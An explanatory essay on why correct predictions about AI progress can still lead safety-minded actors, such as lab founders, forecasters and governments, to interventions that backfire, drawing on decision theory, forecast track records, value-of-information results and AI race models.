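# When accurate predictions about AI lead to interventions that backfire

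## What does it mean for a correct prediction to lead to a harmful intervention?

Since the early 2000s, a small number of researchers, donors and writers have predicted that artificial intelligence would become extremely powerful, perhaps within their lifetimes, and that it could end in catastrophe. Much of their concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The loose network that formed around this concern is called the AI safety community. Some members founded or funded companies to build AI more carefully than others would. Other members studied how to control AI systems, warned the public, or pressed governments to act.

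Each of these is an intervention, an action meant to change an outcome. Critics, many of them inside the community, suspect that several backfired, meaning that they left the actor further from their own goal than doing nothing would have. They mainly suspect the founding of the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, some kinds of safety research, public warnings about AI, and US limits on exports of advanced chips.

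DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier laboratories, companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. Training and running these models takes enormous computing power, or compute, so a government might hope to slow a rival by withholding chips. Most of these interventions aimed to avoid or soften an AI race, a competition in which developers or states gain by reaching advanced AI first and so have a reason to take less care.

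Eli Tyre taught from 2016 to 2021 at the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to the community, and now works for Palisade Research. In a forum comment, Tyre wrote that a community can be clever enough to identify the most important problem in the world and still not know how to affect it for the better, and thought that combination dangerous. Tyre also admitted to having spent years recruiting for a research programme without being able to judge whether the research was any good. Helping to create frontier laboratories looked bad on its face to Tyre, but whether it did harm depends on knock-on effects and on what would have happened otherwise.

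*Understanding vs. impact*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes a similar gap. Aaronson has met some of the people who run the technology industry and does not know how to get them to do good things rather than bad ones. Aaronson's impression is that earlier attempts by very smart and motivated people have had "uneven results, to put it mildly". Aaronson also raises a hope, shared by many forecasters, that understanding reality better would bring a better idea of how to improve things. Whether it does depends a good deal on which part of reality is better understood.

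### Three things a person can be right about

A plain forecast gives the probability that something will happen, taking into account what people might do. A conditional forecast gives the probability that it will happen in the cases where someone takes a stated action. An effect forecast estimates how much the action itself changes the outcome.

| Kind of forecast | About rain | About AI |
|---|---|---|
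| Plain | Will it rain tomorrow? | Will someone build AGI by 2035? |
| Conditional | How likely is rain on days when people carry umbrellas? | How likely is disaster in the cases where a worried founder starts a laboratory? |
| Effect | Does carrying an umbrella change the chance of rain? | How much does the founder's decision change the chance of disaster? |

The last two are different, though easy to confuse. Rain is more likely on days when people carry umbrellas, but carrying umbrellas doesn't cause rain.

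What a decision-maker needs to know depends on the decision. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people. One sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, so they only need to know whether rain is likely enough to justify carrying it. The other faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so they need to know whether rain dances cause rain.

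They put the contrast into a formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The change in payoff from a small change in the decision is then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the action. For an umbrella, this is large if it rains and slightly negative if it doesn't, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The second term is the value of the action's effect on the outcome, which takes causal knowledge to estimate. This term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, so a good forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. A rain dance keeps nobody dry, so its first term is zero and its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain. An accurate drought forecast makes people more tempted to try the dance, even though the forecast doesn't make it any more likely to work.

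Umbrella problems can matter a great deal. Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is wasted on someone who will die soon. About 4% of the patients died between one and twelve months afterwards. Among the tenth that a statistical model rated riskiest, using only records from before surgery, 24% died in that period. In a simulation, giving those operations to lower-risk patients instead avoided 10,512 futile procedures and redirected $158 million a year to people who would benefit. The model could guide this choice without anyone knowing how to make a patient live longer. The researchers still had to keep the surgery's own effect out of the prediction, so they excluded deaths in the first month, some of which the surgery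 might have caused.

A method that does better at one task can even do worse at the other. In an example they give, a regression puts the weight of one variable at 1, give or take 0.001, and the weight of a second at 4, give or take 10. Someone who only wants good predictions can do better by shrinking the second, noisy weight, perhaps to zero. This helps the umbrella carrier but not a policymaker who can change only the second variable, because the zero is chosen to reduce noise and doesn't estimate the effect of changing that variable.

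Much forecasting of AI is like predicting rain to decide whether to carry an umbrella. A person can extrapolate from growth in compute and past test scores and correctly predict the pace of progress years ahead without estimating what one more company or one alarming essay would change. That is enough for a small investor deciding whether to buy shares in chipmakers, or a student wondering which careers AI will threaten, because their choices will barely affect how AI develops. A founder who wants to make AGI safer by building it also needs to estimate the company's effect, because the case for the company rests on its changing the outcome.

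### A founder's choice

A founder can correctly predict that AGI is coming and still raise the risk of disaster by starting a company to make it safer. In a hypothetical case, the founder fears that careless developers will build AGI. The chance of disaster is 20% if the founder stays out, and 15% if the founder starts a careful company and nobody reacts. But the new company may also convince others that AGI is near and worth pursuing. If it draws in rivals, everyone hurries and the chance of disaster rises to 28%.

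If p is the probability that entry draws in rivals, the percentage risk after entry is 28p + 15(1 − p), or 15 + 13p. At p = 60%, the risk is 22.8%, higher than the 20% risk of staying out. Entry lowers the risk only if p is below 5/13, or about 38%.

That sum leaves out the forecast that AGI is coming. To include it, suppose that the figures hold only if AGI arrives, that there is no disaster otherwise, and that entry has no effect on whether it arrives. With p at 60%, a founder who gives AGI an even chance faces a 10% risk of disaster by staying out and 11.4% by entering. For a founder who is certain of AGI, the risks are 20% and 22.8%. The extra confidence, even if well founded, doubles the expected harm of entering from 1.4 percentage points to 2.8. If p were 20%, it would double the expected benefit instead. A correct forecast of AGI therefore helps the founder estimate the size of the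 effect, but whether entry helps or harms depends on p. An expert in machine learning may have no particular insight into p, which depends on investors, competitors and governments.

The 20% needs as much scrutiny as p. It is the counterfactual risk, the risk had the founder not acted, so it depends on a guess about what everyone else would have done. Perhaps another entrepreneur was about to start a similar company and would have drawn in much the same rivals. The founder is then largely replaceable, and staying out improves safety less than it seemed to. If the true risk without the founder is 25%, entering lowers it to 22.8%, and entering would still be an improvement for any p below about 77%. Two people can agree on everything that happened after a company opened and still disagree about whether it did harm, because they have different views of what would have happened without it.

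In these terms, 22.8% is a conditional forecast and the 2.8-point rise is an effect forecast. The subtraction is valid here only because, by assumption, nothing but the founder's choice differs between the two worlds, which real founders can't be sure of.

### How sensible people misjudge the effect

Robert K. Merton's article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) lists the ways people can fail to foresee the results of their purposeful actions. According to Mica's *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (2015), scholars almost unanimously credit the article with launching the sociological debate on the subject. Merton added that an unforeseen result need not be bad.

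Merton's first cause of unanticipated consequences is ignorance, which includes cases where too many people respond to an action, and to each other, for anyone to trace all the effects. A founder may have no way of knowing how a dozen investors will read the news of a launch. Merton's next cause is error, and his main example is habit, the assumption that what worked before will work again. A founder whose previous companies attracted little competition might expect the same in a field where the prize is much larger.

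Two further causes involve motive. One is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which a person wants the intended result so badly that they ignore the later consequences. The founder can picture a careful laboratory in the lead without asking how the laboratory in second place will respond. Basic values can also lead people to ignore consequences. Someone who feels a duty to act may regard the action as right in itself and never weigh its results. This seems a real hazard for people who believe that a catastrophe is coming, since doing nothing can feel like complicity. In the invented case, though, staying out is the safer course whenever p is above 38%.

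The last cause is the public prediction. When people hear a forecast, their reaction can change what happens. Merton's example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would concentrate and the masses would grow poorer. The prediction helped spur workers to organise, which slowed the process Marx had described. The reaction can also help bring about the predicted outcome, making the forecast a self-fulfilling prophecy. Announcing that AGI is near and will be immensely powerful could have either effect.

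A better plain forecast of AI progress would remove very little of this. It might reduce ignorance about the technology, but it would not change the founder's habits, hopes or sense of duty, and if published it would give others one more thing to react to.

### What counts as a case

A company can do harm, and a prediction can come true, without the one having much to do with the other. For a real episode to count as a correct prediction that led to a harmful intervention, it has to meet three conditions:

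1. The prediction was on record before the action, and it proved right.
2. The actor took the action because of the prediction.
3. The actor's own goal ended up worse served than it would have been without the action.

The prediction has to be on record because hindsight can distort memory, and many people now remember having seen powerful AI coming. A remark that computers would one day matter a lot is too vague to earn much credit. If the prediction was wrong, the result may still be a disaster, but it is the familiar case of someone acting on a false belief.

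Motive is harder to establish, because people rarely act for one reason. The founder of an AI company may fear careless rivals and also want wealth, fame or the pleasure of solving a hard problem. Governments that restrict chips may have military aims unrelated to any forecast of AGI. If the actor would have done the same thing without the prediction, then the prediction did not lead to the action, even if the action was harmful.

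The third condition measures an action against the goal of the person who took it. If someone starts a business purely for profit and it earns billions while making AI more dangerous, it has not backfired in this sense. A plan that merely fails has not backfired either. Suppose a founder wants to reduce a 20% risk of disaster. The plan backfires only if the risk ends above 20%. If the founder spends ten years and a fortune and the risk stays at 20%, the plan has failed. If the risk falls to 15% but local electricity prices rise, the plan has worked, with a harmful side effect.

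Whether a harmful side effect counts as a backfire depends on the intervention's goal. Suppose a careful AI company also speeds up AI progress for everyone. That is a backfire if its founder wanted the world to have more time to prepare, but a side effect if the founder cared only about who reached AGI first. It matters what the actor said the goal was at the time, because people can redescribe it afterwards to fit whatever happened.

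A choice can meet all three conditions and still have been reasonable when it was made. If p, the chance of attracting rivals, had been 30%, entering would have lowered the expected risk from 20% to 18.9%. Rivals might still have come and pushed the risk to 28%, in which case the founder would have worsened the problem despite choosing well on the information available. A founder who entered with p at 60% and attracted no rivals would have made the world safer, but only by luck.

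## How accurate were the predictions?

Anyone who suspects that an intervention backfired should first check whether the prediction behind it was right. The journalist Dylan Matthews long doubted the predictions about AI. In 2015 Matthews went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and found that most people there wanted to talk about AI risk. In an article for Vox, Matthews worried that a movement able to help the world's poorest people was drifting into speculation about a technology that did not exist. In 2026 Matthews wrote that this had been a clear mistake. The people who had staked their careers on AI had bet well, and Matthews now trusts their community's predictions far more. (Matthews also now works for Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work.)

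Readers replied that being right about AI's course does not show that anyone improved it. One, also a former sceptic, granted that the AI safety community had been right about the technology and had even underestimated its speed, but saw no strong evidence that the community had reduced the danger, since companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable anyway. Another raised the possibility that early safety efforts made the AI race start sooner and run faster, but admitted they hadn't looked into the history. Others pointed to better-staffed government safety institutes and independent testing groups. These replies concern the community's effects, which need their own evidence. Matthews mainly conceded that its forecasts were accurate, which is easier to check.

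### Five predictions

In 2015, Matthews doubted the loose belief that AI would probably improve quickly and had a good chance of reshaping social and economic life. That prediction has come true, though at the time OpenAI did not exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some believers also thought AGI was feasible within decades. Nobody can confirm that until AGI arrives, but the idea has become common. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists public forecasts, including an even chance of AGI by 2033 from users of the forecasting site Metaculus. Even the researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom it describes as sceptical of current designs, puts AGI only about a decade away.

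The early believers were much less accurate about how AI would develop. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, failed to predict the rise of large language models. It therefore did not direct its work towards making them safer. This error was serious because a plan for making AI safe usually depends on what kind of AI people build.

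The expectation that more compute would bring more capability has held up better. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote, "you scale them up, and they learn more". Ajeya Cotra had already based a long 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, on the same idea, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that this part of the report was right. Progress since 2020 has come largely from giant data centres, but better algorithms also contributed. The blog cites estimates that, each year, the compute used to train leading models grew about 3.6-fold and better algorithms made each unit of compute about three times as useful. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied nearly half of the combined growth.

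Bio Anchors is the clearest case of good premises leading to a poor forecast. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using several biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs. Cotra then estimated how fast "effective compute" (compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) was growing, and calculated when there would be enough to train an AGI. The forecast centred on the 2050s. Few people who expect current methods to succeed still believe that, and by 2022 Cotra had revised it to about 2040.

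Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and relied mainly on one study of image recognition. In that study, the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress towards a much broader goal would be slower, and settled on about 30% a year. The actual gain was about 200%. Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this led Cotra to estimate that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. At the actual rate, a thousandfold increase takes less than three years instead of more than five. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

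People disagree about how much credit Cotra still deserves. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the compute needed for AGI was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That is hard to settle before anyone has built AGI. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changed the predicted date. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Cotra's early critics, also had a mixed record. Yudkowsky expected some new method to make the whole calculation irrelevant, which has not happened, but was right that the 2050s were too late.

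Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made bolder claims. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and predicted in a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". The two-year scorecard left both open in mid-2026, since neither deadline had passed. It marked three predictions as on track: that models would outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, that effective compute would keep growing at its earlier pace, and that companies would invest heavily in data centres. Investment had even exceeded the essay's forecast. The scorecard judged that AI revenue was well short of the essay's rough figure of $100 billion a year, but it used figures from the spring. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July, according to Todd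 (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

The one prediction the scorecard marked outright "wrong" was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret algorithms. In mid-2026 the Chinese open models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the best closed ones, at a fraction of the price. A commenter objected that the closed models still lead and that investors clearly value that lead. But Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to lock down their secrets to deny rivals the technology, and a lead of a few months helps that plan much less than a lasting one would. The scorecard's author, who used an AI model for much of the research, also warns that concrete, numerical claims are the easiest to grade. A tally like this can therefore make an essay look more accurate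 than it is when its strategic claims matter more.

The last of the five, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario that follows a fictional company month by month to superhuman AI. It predicted that the impact over the next decade "will be enormous, exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". That is still untested, but the scenario also makes many smaller predictions with dates. It was about right that in mid-2025 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would be impressive in demonstrations but "in practice unreliable". It predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of fixing real software faults by then, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be earning at a rate of $18 billion a year by late 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

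Kokotajlo's organisation, AI Futures Project, graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and put measurable progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about compute. The organisation later raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. An outsider's count, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track in April 2026, and only four as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable.

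The *AI 2027* scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred, though the gap is smaller than its title might suggest. 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were later. They moved their forecasts later during 2025. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought the median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

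### Where the accuracy ran out

These forecasters predicted what the technology would do more accurately than how people would respond to it. A survey shows this difference in the forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Most of them expected AGI-like systems by 2040 and feared the consequences, so their outlook was close to that of the AI safety community. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with what happened.

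| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
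| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from for revenue and public concern than for the tests. An outdated starting figure in the survey caused only part of the revenue error.

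AI 2027 was wrong about similar things. Its authors consider their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, though they wonder whether they chose a poor measure of it. They predicted that in mid-2026 China's leadership would "wake up", merge the country's AI projects and put great effort into acquiring compute. As far as they can tell, this has not happened. They also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but early in 2026 they estimated the lead at two months at most.

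A longer record partly supports this pattern. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018. With half credit for near misses, the forecasts issued up to 2024 scored 75% on industry and 63% on research, but only 38% on geopolitics and on investment. The policy forecasts don't fit the pattern, as they scored 67%. The groups are also very small, with four forecasts in geopolitics and six in policy, so one or two different results would change the ranking.

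Many of the predictions that the report got wrong came true later. For someone deciding when to act, such an error in timing can matter as much as a prediction that never comes true. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022, three years later, chips were at the centre of American export controls.

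The founder imagined earlier had to predict whether a new laboratory would draw in rivals, which depends on how investors and competitors behave. The records above give little reason to trust even good forecasters of AI on that question.

### Too slow, too fast and forgotten

Over the past 18 months, the bold forecasters have been roughly right and everyone else too timid, as Matthews's change of mind might suggest. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI even more than AI experts did. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it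 had solved hundreds of other important problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027.

Habit may explain some of the superforecasters' caution. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, notes that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful rule for short-term questions. People who learn it on those questions may also apply it to questions where it fails.

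Other forecasts predicted progress far too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true. The four misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a very small sample, and a site that selects prominent claims will probably include many exaggerated ones. Still, these predictions came from people who knew the field well. Matthews also cites the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as an example of this kind of speculation going badly wrong.

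Failures like these matter because people mostly remember the successes. Suppose 200 commentators each publish a scenario, and each has a 2% chance of being impressively right by luck. On average, four will be right, and there is a 98% chance that at least one will be. The lucky ones get interviews and jobs, and few people reread the rest. Sempere quotes a review of past futurists which found that poor predictors often use a few selected hits to sell their next predictions.

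Kokotajlo is a useful test, having become known through an early success. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Collier (2026) calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay came out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Judged on that essay alone, Kokotajlo could be one of the lucky four. Predictions made after a forecaster becomes known, when people are already watching, are fairer evidence. AI 2027 was such a prediction, and it has done well on technology so far. Cotra was already known for Bio Anchors before coming third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. Luck is a poor explanation for both records, although neither is much evidence of how accurate forecasts ten or twenty years ahead will be.

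### Which predictions can support a case

Several of the predictions were accurate enough to start from. By 2015, there was a broad belief that AI would improve quickly and become enormously important. By 2020, there was a recorded prediction that more compute would keep producing more capable systems. *Situational Awareness* was also accurate enough in its near-term forecasts of computing power and investment, as was AI 2027 in its forecasts of technical progress, although it predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

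People who planned for AGI in the 2050s probably had the wrong date. Those who expected open models to fade misjudged the options a rival would have. If their actions did harm, bad forecasts were part of the reason. It is too early to judge Aschenbrenner's predictions of AGI by 2027 and a government project.

Nobody has been able to score the prediction that AI could end in catastrophe. As Sempere points out, such a question may not resolve until it is too late, and if a warning leads people to take precautions, the lack of a disaster doesn't show that the warning was wrong. A founder who started a laboratory because powerful AI was coming acted on a prediction that has held up, but the prediction that careless rivals would otherwise cause a disaster is still unproven.

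## Why can better information make the outcome worse?

When one person makes a decision that nobody else reacts to, free information never makes the outcome worse on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) cites a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey as forerunners of the argument.

The umbrella shows why the result holds. Suppose that carrying one costs 2 points of annoyance, getting soaked costs 10, and the chance of rain is 30%. Without a forecast, leaving the umbrella at home costs 3 points on average, so it is better to carry it every day and lose 2. With a perfect forecast, a person carries it only when rain is coming and loses 0.6 points on average. Even a useless forecast does no harm, because they can ignore it and go on losing 2. In symbols, where V(a) is the value of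 an action a, and e is whatever the evidence turns out to be,

Σ P(e) × max E[V(a) | e] ≥ max E[V(a)]

The left side is the expected value of looking at the evidence and then picking the best action, and the right side is the expected value of picking without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who looks can still pick the action they would have picked without looking. They may do worse on a particular day because of a forecast, but not on average.

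Good assumed that the person has definite probabilities and updates them correctly. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can only put the chance of rain somewhere between 10% and 40%. More importantly here, the result also assumes that making the observation doesn't change anything that affects whether the person's actions succeed. Forecasting rain doesn't change whether it rains, but rivals, investors and governments read public forecasts and act on them, even if the person ignores them.

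### A forecast that destroys a bargain

Two farmers each have a crop worth 100. They know that one of them will lose the whole crop, and each is equally likely to be the one. If they agree to share whatever survives, each is sure to get 50. But if an accurate public forecast reveals who will lose the crop before they make the agreement, the other farmer no longer has any reason to share, so one ends up with 100 and the other with nothing.

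The total harvest hasn't changed, but both farmers were worse off, judged before they knew what the forecast would say. Suppose that each farmer's utility, or satisfaction, is the square root of their income, so extra money matters less the more they have. Pooling gives each a utility of √50, or about 7.1. With the forecast, each has an even chance of an income of 100 or 0, which gives an average utility of 5. A certain income of 25 would give the same utility, so each farmer would pay up to 25, half of their pooled share, to keep the forecast secret.

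*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed more generally that a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. The forecast would have done no harm if the farmers had signed a binding agreement first. And if the farmer who is going to lose the crop can rescue more than about 17 of the 100 by harvesting early, the forecast leaves both farmers better off in expectation, even without a pool. *The Two Faces of Information* combines both effects in one economic model, in which public information helps people protect themselves but leaves them fewer risks to share.

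Better information could similarly prevent a deal between AI rivals. Two companies that don't know which of them will win might both agree to share the gains and develop AI more slowly. If a convincing forecast shows which company will win, that company has less reason to agree.

Hirshleifer also explains why people would produce forecasts that don't benefit the community. In one example, a trader will own 200 units of corn if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad. A trader who privately learns that it will be good can exchange the now worthless claim to the 80 units for more good-harvest corn at the old prices, and finish with 333 units instead of 200. The gain comes entirely from other traders. If everyone learns the news at once, prices adjust and nobody gains. The informed trader also has a strong incentive to publish the news after trading, so a forecast can be very profitable for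 the forecaster without being worth anything to its readers.

### Racing with and without information

In a race, information can also change how much care people take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

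A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability decides most races, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own.

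When two teams are bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows any team's capability, including its own, so the risk of disaster is zero. A small cut in safety would raise a team's chance of winning, but it would also make its AI more dangerous in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. At these values the two effects cancel, so neither team gains by cutting safety.

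If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. Weak teams skimp on safety because they would otherwise have little chance of winning, and the overall risk is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, everything depends on the gap between them. A leader who is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3. To overtake, the other team would have to abandon all precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it holds back. But the leader's own AI now has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. To average over all possible gaps, Armstrong and colleagues give a formula that holds when μ is at least e:

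risk = (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ) − μ / (e(n + 1)) + 1

With these numbers, it gives 1/12 − 2/3 + 1 = 5/12, or about 42%.

The teams are just as able and just as hostile in all three cases, and only their knowledge differs. By Good's theorem, a team could still only gain by learning its own capability if the other team's behaviour stayed fixed. The danger comes from both teams learning and adjusting to each other.

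Adding teams usually makes matters worse. The same formulas give these risks for e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If μ is 10 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only a weak winner is dangerous and five teams are rarely all weak. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both enmity (e) and μ at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private. Lowering enmity always reduces the risk, and halving it in the original public case reduces the risk from 42% to 23%.

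On these figures, a founder who joins a public race between two teams raises the risk from 42% to 53%. That doesn't settle whether a careful founder should enter, because the model assumes that every team has the same enmity toward its rivals and the same incentive to skimp on safety. That assumption doesn't fit a founder who would be happy to see a careful rival win.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to the case with no information, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now that companies can compare their models on public tests. *AI 2027* also describes the leading companies as close together, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the danger is greatest when the gap is small and the companies can see it.

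### When openness helps

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k₁ and k₂ are two states' capabilities after subtracting their safety, then the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and more than 99% of the time when m is 10. When m is high, even a small advantage is worth a sacrifice in safety, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

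In the model, revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners on safety if they learn they are closely matched. In the case plotted, when m is below about 6, making every state's capability public is safer than letting each state know only its own. Above that, it is more dangerous. States that know no capabilities, including their own, are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

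Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would give up the contest. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public figures might have prevented that race. But when the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 gave the public accurate information, the United States saw that its rival was slightly ahead and hurried its own satellite programme. These examples fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose them as illustrations, one for each combination of large or small gap and public or private information.

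Better information about physics helped intensify the race to build the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to predict how long the work would take. Spending soared and secrecy tightened. Better information about Germany might have calmed the race. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

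Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make states take needless risks. Their example was the claim that language models would soon lead to human-level AI, which looks much less like hype now than in 2023. But in their model, a correct forecast can also be dangerous: if it convinces two governments that a small lead in AI will be decisive, both have a reason to take less care.

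Progress in safety can also either lower or raise the risk of disaster. Suppose a new method halves the speed a team must give up to be completely safe. In the 2013 model this is equivalent to doubling μ, and it lowers the risk from 33% to 8% for two bitter enemies who know only their own capabilities. Now suppose the method instead halves the chance that a careless team causes a disaster. In the earlier case, where neither team knew anything and both chose complete safety, both teams now drop every precaution because carelessness is less dangerous, and the risk rises from zero to 50%. Armstrong and colleagues discuss neither method, but both results follow from their assumptions.

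*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model of when a state that is behind will use a technology before learning to control its risks. In the model, the state waits until it has caught up if it is not very capable or if the rivalry is only moderate, so the main concern is a capable state that is behind in an intense rivalry.

All of these models assume that teams calculate their best choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave by having pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe option. The risk from unsafe choices accumulated up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' unsafe choices reflected their appetite for risk, their early habits, what their opponent did and the fear of falling behind. This supports the idea that people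 react to rivals. But each participant's unsafe choices put only that participant at risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone, and the three groups differed in their level of risk, not in what participants knew about each other.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The race models treat capabilities as facts that people discover, but behaviour may depend on the forecasts made about it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still be correct. If the prediction and the outcome both lie between 0 and 100%, and the outcome changes continuously with the prediction, then at least one prediction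 will still be correct after everyone has heard it.

An accurate prediction can still do harm if acting on it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 10% plus half of whatever the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% will default. If it corrects its prediction to 15%, the rate rises to 17.5%, and further corrections take both figures towards 20%, where the prediction is exactly right. If the bank instead predicted no risk and set its interest rates accordingly, the prediction would be less accurate but better for the borrowers, because only 10% would default.

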